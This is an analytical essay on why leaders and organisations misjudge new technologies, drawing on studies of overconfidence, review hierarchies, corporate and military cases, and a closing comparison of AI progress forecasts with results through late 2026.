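Experience in government did not seem to protect officials from overconfidence. Friedman gave one war college group's survey to 775 people recruited online, who were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did better. When they said an event had a 95 per cent chance, it happened about 85 per cent of the time. The officials' overconfidence appeared in all nineteen groups, among soldiers and civilians, and among Americans and other nationalities.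 The officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future, although those questions may have been harder.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were shown was true. Half of one group might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two halves' average estimates should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 pairs of questions they added up to 110 per cent on average, and 244 of the pairs came to more than 100.

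If this result extends to technology, the direction of a leader's error may depend on the wording of the question. A general asked "Will this weapon work within ten years?" would overestimate the chance of success, while one asked "Will it take longer than ten years?" would underestimate it. Because overconfidence makes leaders too sure of either answer, it cannot alone explain a general tendency to underestimate new technologies. Friedman recommends spreading the probability across several possible outcomes instead of judging one statement, which would also suit the five questions leaders face about a technology.

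### Two minutes of training

Friedman also told a random group of officials, before they started, that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. This material included a graph of the errors, and officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for officials who had not seen it. Greater caution accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement.

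This was a large effect for two minutes' work, but the trained officials still scored worse than 0.25. The training lowered their confidence, though not enough, and gave them no new knowledge. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the caution lasted. Training also helped in the Good Judgment Project, where forecasters randomly assigned to an hour-long online course did significantly better than the others.

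Quick survey answers also differ from a government's considered judgement. Friedman describes three smaller studies of intelligence analysts' forecasts, which reached conflicting results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East were underconfident. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 American forecasts were poorly calibrated, too confident on some subjects and not confident enough on others. Nicholas Miller examined 199 American judgements about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and found the early ones quite overconfident and the later ones better. Miller's subject is the closest to technology, and his finding of early overconfidence fits the CIA's narrow range of dates for the first Soviet bomb. The Canadian study shows that people with time, colleagues and a reputation to protect are not inevitably overconfident.

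### Power and advice

A leader with poor intuition can still decide well by listening to someone with better judgement. A 2011 paper by See, Morrison and colleagues, *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, examined whether power makes people less willing to listen. In this kind of experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's and then gives a final answer. How far the answer moves towards the advice shows how much weight the person gave it.

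Forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb show why it matters how far a leader adjusts towards other people's estimates. General Groves guessed that the bomb would take up to twenty years. Bush and Conant's upper figure was four years, which proved correct. If Groves had moved halfway towards their figure, he would have said twelve years and halved his error from sixteen years to eight. Moving a quarter of the way would have left him twelve years out.

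See and colleagues carried out four studies. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how much the professionals took advice. In the second, participants did an advice-taking task and reported how powerful they felt. In the last two, the researchers varied the participants' power. In all four, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own opinions. In the final experiment, they were also less accurate.

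The survey involved people with real jobs, but it cannot show that power caused the behaviour, since confident people may be more likely to get promoted. The last two studies do show cause and effect, but only for a brief sense of power that a researcher created. The survey and these two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone. Later experiments have found that powerful people discount advice even from experts, though ignoring advice is a mistake only when the adviser knows something useful.

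### Managers, creators and politicians

People who choose between new ideas may also judge them differently from people who create them. In a 2016 study, Justin Berg, who studies creativity in organisations, compared managers and performers in the circus industry. The 339 professionals forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, and Berg checked their forecasts against the reactions of 13,248 audience members. The performers who created acts were more accurate than the managers about other people's novel acts, but had no such advantage when judging their own.

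Berg then ran a laboratory experiment, which suggested that creators did better because their work involves producing ideas as well as evaluating them. Managers mostly evaluate, and may become used to looking for reasons to reject ideas. Berg studied the circus rather than technology, but the result resembles the split at AT&T over packet switching between the engineers at Bell Labs and the managers at headquarters. If Berg's finding applies to technology, a leader should consult people who invent things in the same field, but should not rely on the inventor of the technology being judged.

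In 2018, Jennifer Mueller and colleagues found that people in a decision-making role rated a new idea as less creative if there were signs that few others approved of it, and that people without the role were less affected. The researchers' explanation is that the role makes people think about economic risk. A new technology has few admirers, so this habit would make a leader slow to back it at first and perhaps too willing once it became fashionable, as lenders were during the telecoms boom. However, the researchers measured opinions of creativity, not whether the ideas later succeeded.

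The clearest test of people in high office is a 2018 study by Lior Sheffer and colleagues, who gave the same kinds of decision to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as the citizens. They were more likely to keep paying for a failing policy because they had already spent money on it, and more attached to whichever option the researchers described as the existing policy. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or losses.

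The experimental decisions concerned public policy in general, not technology, and politicians might be more careful when real money is at stake. But both tendencies that were stronger in politicians could affect research funding. Attachment to existing policy would make them slower to start funding a new technology, and reluctance to write off money already spent would make them slower to cancel a project that was not working.

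## How organisations filter news of a new technology

News of a new technology usually passes through several people before it reaches a leader. Sometimes one person stops it, as Lyman Briggs did when he locked the British uranium papers in his safe. But an organisation can also lose good ideas when everyone in it is honest and fairly competent, because so many people have to agree before it acts.

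*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models two ways of combining the judgements of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it, while in a polyarchy, any reviewer can start a project alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to committees of any size.

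### Three reviewers

Suppose that three reviewers each independently pass a good proposal with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If all three must approve, a good proposal gets through with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and a bad one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If one approval is enough, a proposal fails only when all three reject it, so a good one gets through with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

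| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 70% | 20% |
| All three must approve | 34% | 0.8% |
| Any two must approve | 78% | 10% |
| Any one can approve | 97% | 49% |

If three reviewers each independently reject 30 per cent of good proposals, and all three must approve, the organisation will reject about two thirds of its good proposals. An outsider who saw this result might think the organisation was full of timid people.

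The best number of approvals to require depends on how much a good project gains compared with what a bad one loses. Suppose that 10 in every 100 proposals are good. Among those that exactly one of the three reviewers approves, there are about 18 bad proposals for each good one, so one approval should be enough only if a good project gains more than about 18 times what a bad one loses. Among those with exactly two approvals, there are about two bad proposals for each good one, so requiring all three is best when a good project gains less than about twice what a bad one loses. Requiring all three could suit a new flavour of toothpaste, but not a technology that might repay its cost a hundred times.

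Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that returns vary far more on innovative projects than on routine ones. He also suspects that reviewers reject very good projects more often when the projects are unfamiliar, because there are few past examples for comparison and even experts struggle to explain them to one another. Suppose unfamiliarity cut each reviewer's chance of passing a good proposal from 0.7 to 0.4. With three reviewers, only 6 per cent of such proposals would pass if all three had to approve, but 78 per cent would pass if one approval were enough. Sah gives the example of the photocopier, for which almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see an attractive market. Xerox did see one and could proceed without the others' agreement, whereas Paul Baran's proposal for packet switching depended on AT&T alone.

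### What the model assumes

The calculation treats the reviewers' errors as independent, so one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. But people who trained together or read the same summary tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers always agreed, they would pass 70 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones under every rule. If they agreed automatically half the time and judged independently otherwise, requiring all three approvals would pass 52 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones. Extra reviewers with the same background therefore provide less protection against bad projects than the table shows, though they also reject fewer good ones.

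The model also leaves out several ways people respond to the rules. Sah notes that a reviewer with the final say should set a higher standard than one whose decision someone else will check. He also expects inventors to stop developing unfamiliar projects if organisations almost always reject them. After some years, the managers of such an organisation could truthfully report that they had received no good proposals.

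According to Csaszar's *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012), new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive, and IBM once let any department veto a project started anywhere in the firm. If 40 independent reviewers each passed 95 per cent of good proposals, only 13 per cent of good proposals would pass them all. The true figure was probably higher, since the reviews can't have been independent and people improve a proposal between reviews.

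Csaszar also carried out the first large test of the model, using 153,457 decisions to buy shares by 609 American mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Shares suit the purpose because their prices show how the ones a fund turned down performed, whereas nobody usually knows what a rejected invention would have become. Funds whose managers could each buy alone bought 30–50 per cent more stocks than funds whose managers had to agree on purchases. They missed fewer winners and bought more losers, as the model predicts.

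Structure alone accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in either kind of error. The two effects cancelled out because missing a $1 gain costs a fund as much as losing $1. They would not cancel out for a technology like radar, where a miss could harm a country far more than a few failed experiments would.

### Where chief executives look

A proposal also needs a leader who is paying attention. In *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, Kaplan (2008) followed 71 communications firms through the arrival of fibre optics and used chief executives' letters to shareholders to measure what the executives were paying attention to. Their attention, the firm's existing abilities and its incentives were each separately associated with how much the firm later invested in optical technology. Firms changed most when all three favoured the new technology, but a chief executive's attention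 could partly make up for weak abilities or incentives.

Eggers and Kaplan (2009), in *Cognition and Renewal*, studied when firms entered the fibre-optic market. They used a hazard-rate model, which estimates the chance that a firm not yet in a market will enter it in the next period. Firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid attention to the new technology and the industry it affected, and later when the executives concentrated on existing technologies. Yadav, Prabhu and Chandy, in *Managing the Future*, reported a similar link between chief executives' attention and American retail banks' adoption of internet banking.

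Letters to shareholders are an imperfect measure, because staff often help to write them and a firm already planning to enter a market has reason to mention that market. These studies also measure investment and speed rather than good judgement. Fibre-optic firms that expanded eagerly in the late 1990s suffered badly when the telecoms boom collapsed, so a chief executive who ignored fibre optics might have saved shareholders a lot of money.

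Kaplan also watched how a company she called CommCorp made decisions. After the crash, Hugh, a senior scientist, proposed investing aggressively in fibre networks to give consumers better access. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that his colleagues disputed the future value of fibre, the likely demand and whether optical technology was appropriate at all. According to Emirates 24/7's *Internal wrangling can help lead way*, Hugh and an associate described the project differently to reduce opposition and win supporters. The company then invested a small amount in a single product line.

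In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers accept or reject a fixed proposal, but Hugh's proposal shrank as he sought support for it. A chief executive who saw only the final version would not have learned how much Hugh thought was at stake. Fibre later reached many homes, although a company short of cash after the crash might not have survived long enough to profit.

### Polaroid, Kodak and the small disk drive

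Polaroid's leaders had plenty of information about digital photography. According to Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Technology & Strategy*, the company's sales grew by 23 per cent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Its managers believed that long-term research produced great products and that the company made its profit on film, as a razor company does on blades.

Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, found that Polaroid's faith in research and its faith in film had opposite effects on its move into digital cameras. Faith in research led the company to start work on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera. But faith in film made senior managers reluctant to sell a camera that didn't use it. When the digital group offered them a profit margin of 38 per cent, they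 replied that film earned 70 per cent. By the time Polaroid launched its camera in 1996, about 40 other firms were selling digital cameras. Polaroid's leaders had understood that the technology would work, but they had trouble imagining a different way to make money.

Eastman Kodak is the more famous example, but perhaps a worse one, because its failure is weak evidence that its leaders never got the news. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, observes that most accounts blame inertia and describe a company that underestimated the chance of technological change and invested too little. Yet a Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, the company later spent billions of dollars on digital technology, and by 2005 it was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States. The cameras earned far less than film had, and phones soon replaced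 most of them.

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, drew broader conclusions about established firms, mainly from the makers of hard-disk drives. He found that established drive makers usually led in improvements their customers wanted, but often came late to smaller drives, which at first held less data and suited a different kind of computer. In 1985, engineers at Seagate, a large manufacturer, built prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's customers, who made desktop computers and wanted more storage, not a smaller drive. Sales forecasts fell and managers shelved the project. New companies sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, and Seagate began selling its own in 1988.

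Everyone at Seagate may have passed on accurate information. Customers truthfully described what they wanted, but the staff had not asked the companies that would want something else. Early estimates of demand for computers were wrong for much the same reason, because they covered only the uses people already had.

Later researchers have disputed how much the disk-drive story proves:

- Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found in 2002 that firms with more experience in older drive markets were more likely to enter the new ones, which is hard to square with the idea that experience blinded them.
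- The historian Jill Lepore pointed out in 2014 that Seagate remained one of the biggest manufacturers. It even bought Conner Peripherals, the newcomer that had beaten it to the portable market.
- In 2017 the economist Mitsuru Igami estimated that at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers came from the fear that new drives would take sales from old ones. A manager who delays for that reason may have understood the technology perfectly well.

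Being new was also risky. By Christensen's own figures, 109 of 129 firms that entered the industry between 1976 and 1995 failed.

An organisation can respond to news before its leaders accept it. Yadav and colleagues quote an account by Intel's Andrew Grove, in which senior managers clung to beliefs formed by earlier successes while planners and financial analysts worked from the numbers. Intel gave factory space to whichever products earned the most, so its planners had moved most production from memory chips to microprocessors by the time the executives decided to leave the memory business in 1985. Grove wrote that it took "unrelenting red ink" to persuade him and his colleagues.

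### Who gets promoted

In peacetime, armed forces have no sales figures to reveal their mistakes, and they promote almost all their leaders from within. Stephen Rosen, a political scientist, argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that a new way of fighting takes hold when respected senior officers make it possible for younger officers who specialise in it to reach high rank. Without that prospect, able officers avoid the new specialism or leave it, and few of the people who later allocate the budget understand it. Rosen thought that talented people, time and information mattered more to innovation than money.

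His best-known example is the aircraft carrier. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933, backed a 1926 law that reserved command of carriers for qualified airmen. He also encouraged older officers to take flying courses so that aviation would have senior men at once. In Britain, the Royal Air Force controlled the Navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, so an ambitious naval officer had little reason to specialise in flying. Britain had pioneered the carrier, but it entered the Second World War with worse carrier aircraft than the United States or Japan.

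Rosen's explanation conflicts with that of Barry Posen, another political scientist, who argued in 1984 that armed forces seldom change much unless civilians push them. Posen credits ministers with Britain's fighter defences, while Rosen credits officers who had worked on the problem since the First World War. The dispute is hard to settle because officers and ministers worked together and both made real decisions.

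A promotion path creates advocates for a technology whether or not the technology is worth backing. Moffett was also the Navy's chief supporter of giant rigid airships. He died in April 1933 when the *Akron* crashed in a storm off New Jersey, killing 73 of the 76 people on board. Its sister ship, the *Macon*, was lost less than two years later, and the Navy built no more rigid airships.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

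*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the RAND historian Roberta Wohlstetter, is the standard account of how warnings get lost. Wohlstetter called evidence pointing to a particular danger a "signal" and the irrelevant or misleading material around it "noise". American officials had many signals of the Japanese attack, but she argued that they had even more noise and could easily tell the two apart only afterwards.

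In September 1941, Tokyo divided Pearl Harbor into five areas and asked its consul in Honolulu to report the positions of ships by area. American codebreakers translated the message in October. It now looks like preparation for an air raid, but Japan was also asking about ships in other ports, and some officers in Washington thought the message was meant to shorten the consul's reports. To protect the codebreaking, couriers showed such messages to a few senior people and then took them away, so hardly anyone could compare them. The commanders in Hawaii did not receive them.

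On 27 November 1941, the Navy's commander at Pearl Harbor received a war warning that listed likely targets in South-East Asia. The Army's commander in Hawaii received a separate message the same day and prepared for sabotage by parking his aircraft close together. On the morning of the attack, radar operators at Opana detected the Japanese aircraft and reported them, but the lieutenant who took their call assumed they were the American bombers he was expecting.

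Some of the misleading information before the attack on Pearl Harbor was about technology. Early in 1941 the Navy Department told the fleet's commander that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water, and Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep. In June it corrected this, warning that shallow water alone did not make any anchorage safe, but added that an attack was much more likely in 60 feet or more. The fleet went without torpedo nets. Japanese engineers finished adapting their torpedoes for shallow water only weeks before the attack, so even a very good American intelligence service might not have found out in time.

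Telling people to be more alert does little to solve this problem. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports, of which ten matter, and its staff flag 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the rest. The leader will get nine important reports and about 500 useless ones. If staff flag more reports, they will miss fewer important ones but give the leader more false alarms to ignore. Hawaii had already had a false alarm in June 1940, when it went on alert for an attack that never came.

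### Optimism about weapons

The reverse problem is common in American defence spending, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026). In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that "all major engineering problems have been solved" for a proposed defence against ballistic missiles. The Army opened one site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and closed it within months because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. It cancelled the gun in 2021, partly because the barrel wore out quickly and ships could not easily supply the power.

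Lin first identifies psychological causes. Developers who commit the planning fallacy estimate time and cost from the best case and ignore how similar projects turned out. Motivated reasoning leads people to ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about the rest. People also judge from what a briefing includes and forget what it leaves out. For example, developers trained an experimental target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When tested on images of several missiles seen from almost overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time and reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. A demonstration using the original kind of image would not have revealed this failure.

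Military culture can reinforce these habits. Lin thinks that the American forces' "can-do" ethos, which serves soldiers well in battle, makes it hard for engineers to say that something won't work. The director of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, declared that "we can do just about anything, technically". After spending tens of billions of dollars, the programme had led to no deployed defences. Lin also traces the optimism to the Second World War, because radar and the atomic bomb convinced many Americans that technology wins wars. If he is right, the successes that people now cite against sceptics helped cause later overestimates of what technology could do.

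Lin's organisational explanation is the most useful for a leader, because it concerns who is giving the advice. Programme managers want above all to keep their programmes going, and a candid report of a programme's problems could help a rival take its budget. Some managers therefore exaggerate on purpose, which Lin calls strategic misrepresentation, while others come to believe their own case. Either way, the leader receives an optimistic report, and outsiders can't tell whether the manager believes it.

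Lin chose technologies that people had called revolutionary, including several that failed, so his examples cannot show how often military optimism is wrong. He also gives a counterexample, the satellite system that became GPS. Government auditors criticised it in 1977 because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, but American forces now depend on the system so heavily that they worry about losing it.

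A new technology can also work and still weaken the military service that adopts it. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist, argued in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that this is most likely when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The service then gambles on a new capability to close the gap, and cuts older ones to pay for it before anyone knows whether the new one is good enough.

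Kuo's main case is British armour. Between the wars, the British Army had an empire to garrison and little money, and it strongly believed that tanks could fight with little help from infantry and artillery. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, its tanks repeatedly attacked German anti-tank guns without enough support and suffered heavy losses. Poor tank design, training and generalship also contributed, and we cannot tell from one case how much each factor mattered. But the Germans used tanks successfully in the same desert, in close cooperation with other arms, so the British had overestimated what tanks could do with little support more than they had overestimated the tank itself.

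### When organisations reject too much or buy too much

The same reviewers can reject too many good proposals and keep too many bad programmes. In the earlier example, requiring three approvals stopped more than 99 per cent of bad proposals. But once a programme has staff, contractors and supporters in Congress, cancelling it may require all three reviewers to agree. Though each still recognises a bad project 80 per cent of the time, all three do so only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). Nearly half the bad programmes that got in, perhaps because leaders waived the usual reviews in a crisis, would survive an attempt to cancel them.

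Leaders relax the rules for starting projects when they are under threat, because missing a useful technology then does more harm. Accepting weaker evidence is reasonable in that case, as it was for British radar, but it lets in bad projects along with good ones. Germany was in mortal danger when it devoted large resources to the V-2 rocket and the Me-262 jet fighter, and Lin argues that these added less than the ordinary weapons it could have had instead.

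Money has less consistent effects. Lenders with plenty of it paid for far too much fibre, but shortages have led to both errors. The US Navy's Bureau of Engineering neglected radar and the British Army gambled on tanks when each was short of money. This may be because the Army expected tanks to replace soldiers it could not afford, while radar in 1930 would have been an extra expense.

Who is responsible for the problem probably explains more. Air Marshal Dowding needed to find bombers, and could have dropped radar for anything that found them better. The manager of a rail-gun programme is responsible for the gun itself, and so has a strong reason to keep believing in it. At Seagate, nobody was responsible for the needs of portable-computer makers, so nobody argued for the small drive. A leader would therefore expect to overlook technologies that nobody is responsible for, and to overrate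 those whose managers have nothing else to offer.

Being responsible for a problem gives people a reason to judge a new technology well, but not the ability, so some still misjudge it. AT&T was responsible for America's long-distance telephone service and still rejected packet switching, perhaps because it was a monopoly and would not lose customers by being wrong.

Giving one able person the problem and the budget would avoid many of the losses in Sah and Stiglitz's model, but it would also make results less predictable. Sah compares dividing authority with dividing a fortune among investment managers. If the managers are equally good on average, giving all the money to one leaves the expected return unchanged but makes the result vary more. Moffett had unusual influence over naval aviation, and he gave the Navy both its carriers and its airships.

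## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Most scored AI forecasts come from people who could not commit an organisation's money. Researchers, superforecasters and members of the public have answered survey questions about what would happen by specific dates, and company heads have made less precise predictions in interviews and essays. Very few forecasts of either kind come from ministers or officials.

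The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions in August and September 2025. The experts were 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

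### Officials, executives and AI company staff

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign-policy experts, a group closer to government, who would have the most advanced AI in 2035 and who would govern it. They disagreed about almost everything, but nearly all thought governments were failing to keep pace. Nobody can check their forecasts until 2035.

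According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), company heads have changed strategy radically because they expect that AI might eventually replace whole departments. People often support such expectations with a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, but the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can do.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who replied, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Staff may have learned something about the pace of progress from working at the company, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take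 a job there.

### The length of a task

METR's chart, whose method is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

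If a model's 50 per cent horizon is h hours, its predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 and b is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance on a four-hour task, 80 per cent on a one-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour.

METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. It compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for two hours or do anything a person does in that time.

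The horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Over two years, a horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every 210 days and 48-fold if it doubles every 131 days.

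Analysts trust the growth rate more than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

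By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, close to the January figure.

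### Benchmarks and revenue

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He covers FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. He had expected faster progress on both than most of the panel.

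| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
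| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company heads were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks an outsider would have done well to assume that whatever company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

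He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he assumed that a benchmark score that had risen from 2 to 4 per cent would later rise from 10 to 12, when steady proportional growth would have taken it from 10 to 20. This looks like exponential growth bias in someone who follows the field closely.

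The five results in the table are weaker evidence than five separate surprises, because they probably all result from faster improvement in the same few models. Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes people more likely to look too cautious. A forecast of 32 per cent by December can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

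Some forecasters were too optimistic even about software. ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments that the 50 per cent time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75 per cent in July. However, the scenario's forecast for earnings was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

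A measure can become unreliable before a forecast comes due. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast that the best 50 per cent horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would be about 65 hours by the end of December, well above the forecast range. But METR's task set that spring could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

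A benchmark score also doesn't measure how much better one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores can rank models, but that a small rise could represent a huge gain in ability or almost none. Forecasters who got FrontierMath wrong therefore misjudged a score, and how much that mistake matters in practice depends on what ability the score represents.

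### A Millennium Prize problem

The clearest underestimate was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, and people had solved one by the start of 2026. According to Todd, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

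AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. Researchers were asked when it would be feasible for AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. If the 2024 question was the same, the researchers had moved their date back slightly in a year when AI was improving quickly.

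The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* called the remaining Millennium problems "as far out of reach for AI as they are for humans". A few weeks later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 6 October the company followed with hundreds of manuscripts on other mathematical questions, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer checked every step. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, list both problems among those resolved with substantial help from AI.

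The 2024 median was therefore almost 28 years too late. The framing of the questions may explain some of the error, though no framing would have brought the mathematics forecast close to two years. In 2023 the organisers asked half the researchers for the year when a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34. Researchers gave a date of 2047 for that milestone but 2116 for machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply, though the two milestones are nearly the same.

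LEAP's experts did somewhat better. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This happened, so the experts were right to think it more likely than not, but they did not expect it soon. A 60 per cent chance over 15 years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

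Other forecasts remain open because their conditions are stricter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly mattered to mathematics, but it may never count because a mathematician guided Claude for much of the work.

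A few people had expected such progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with predicting it in July 2025, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that in 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would beat people at proving theorems by 2030, extrapolating from their victories at chess in the 1990s and Go in the 2010s. Mathematicians took this for a joke. His prediction came closer to what happened than the survey of experts did, but people remember it for that reason, and many other extrapolations from two events have been wrong.

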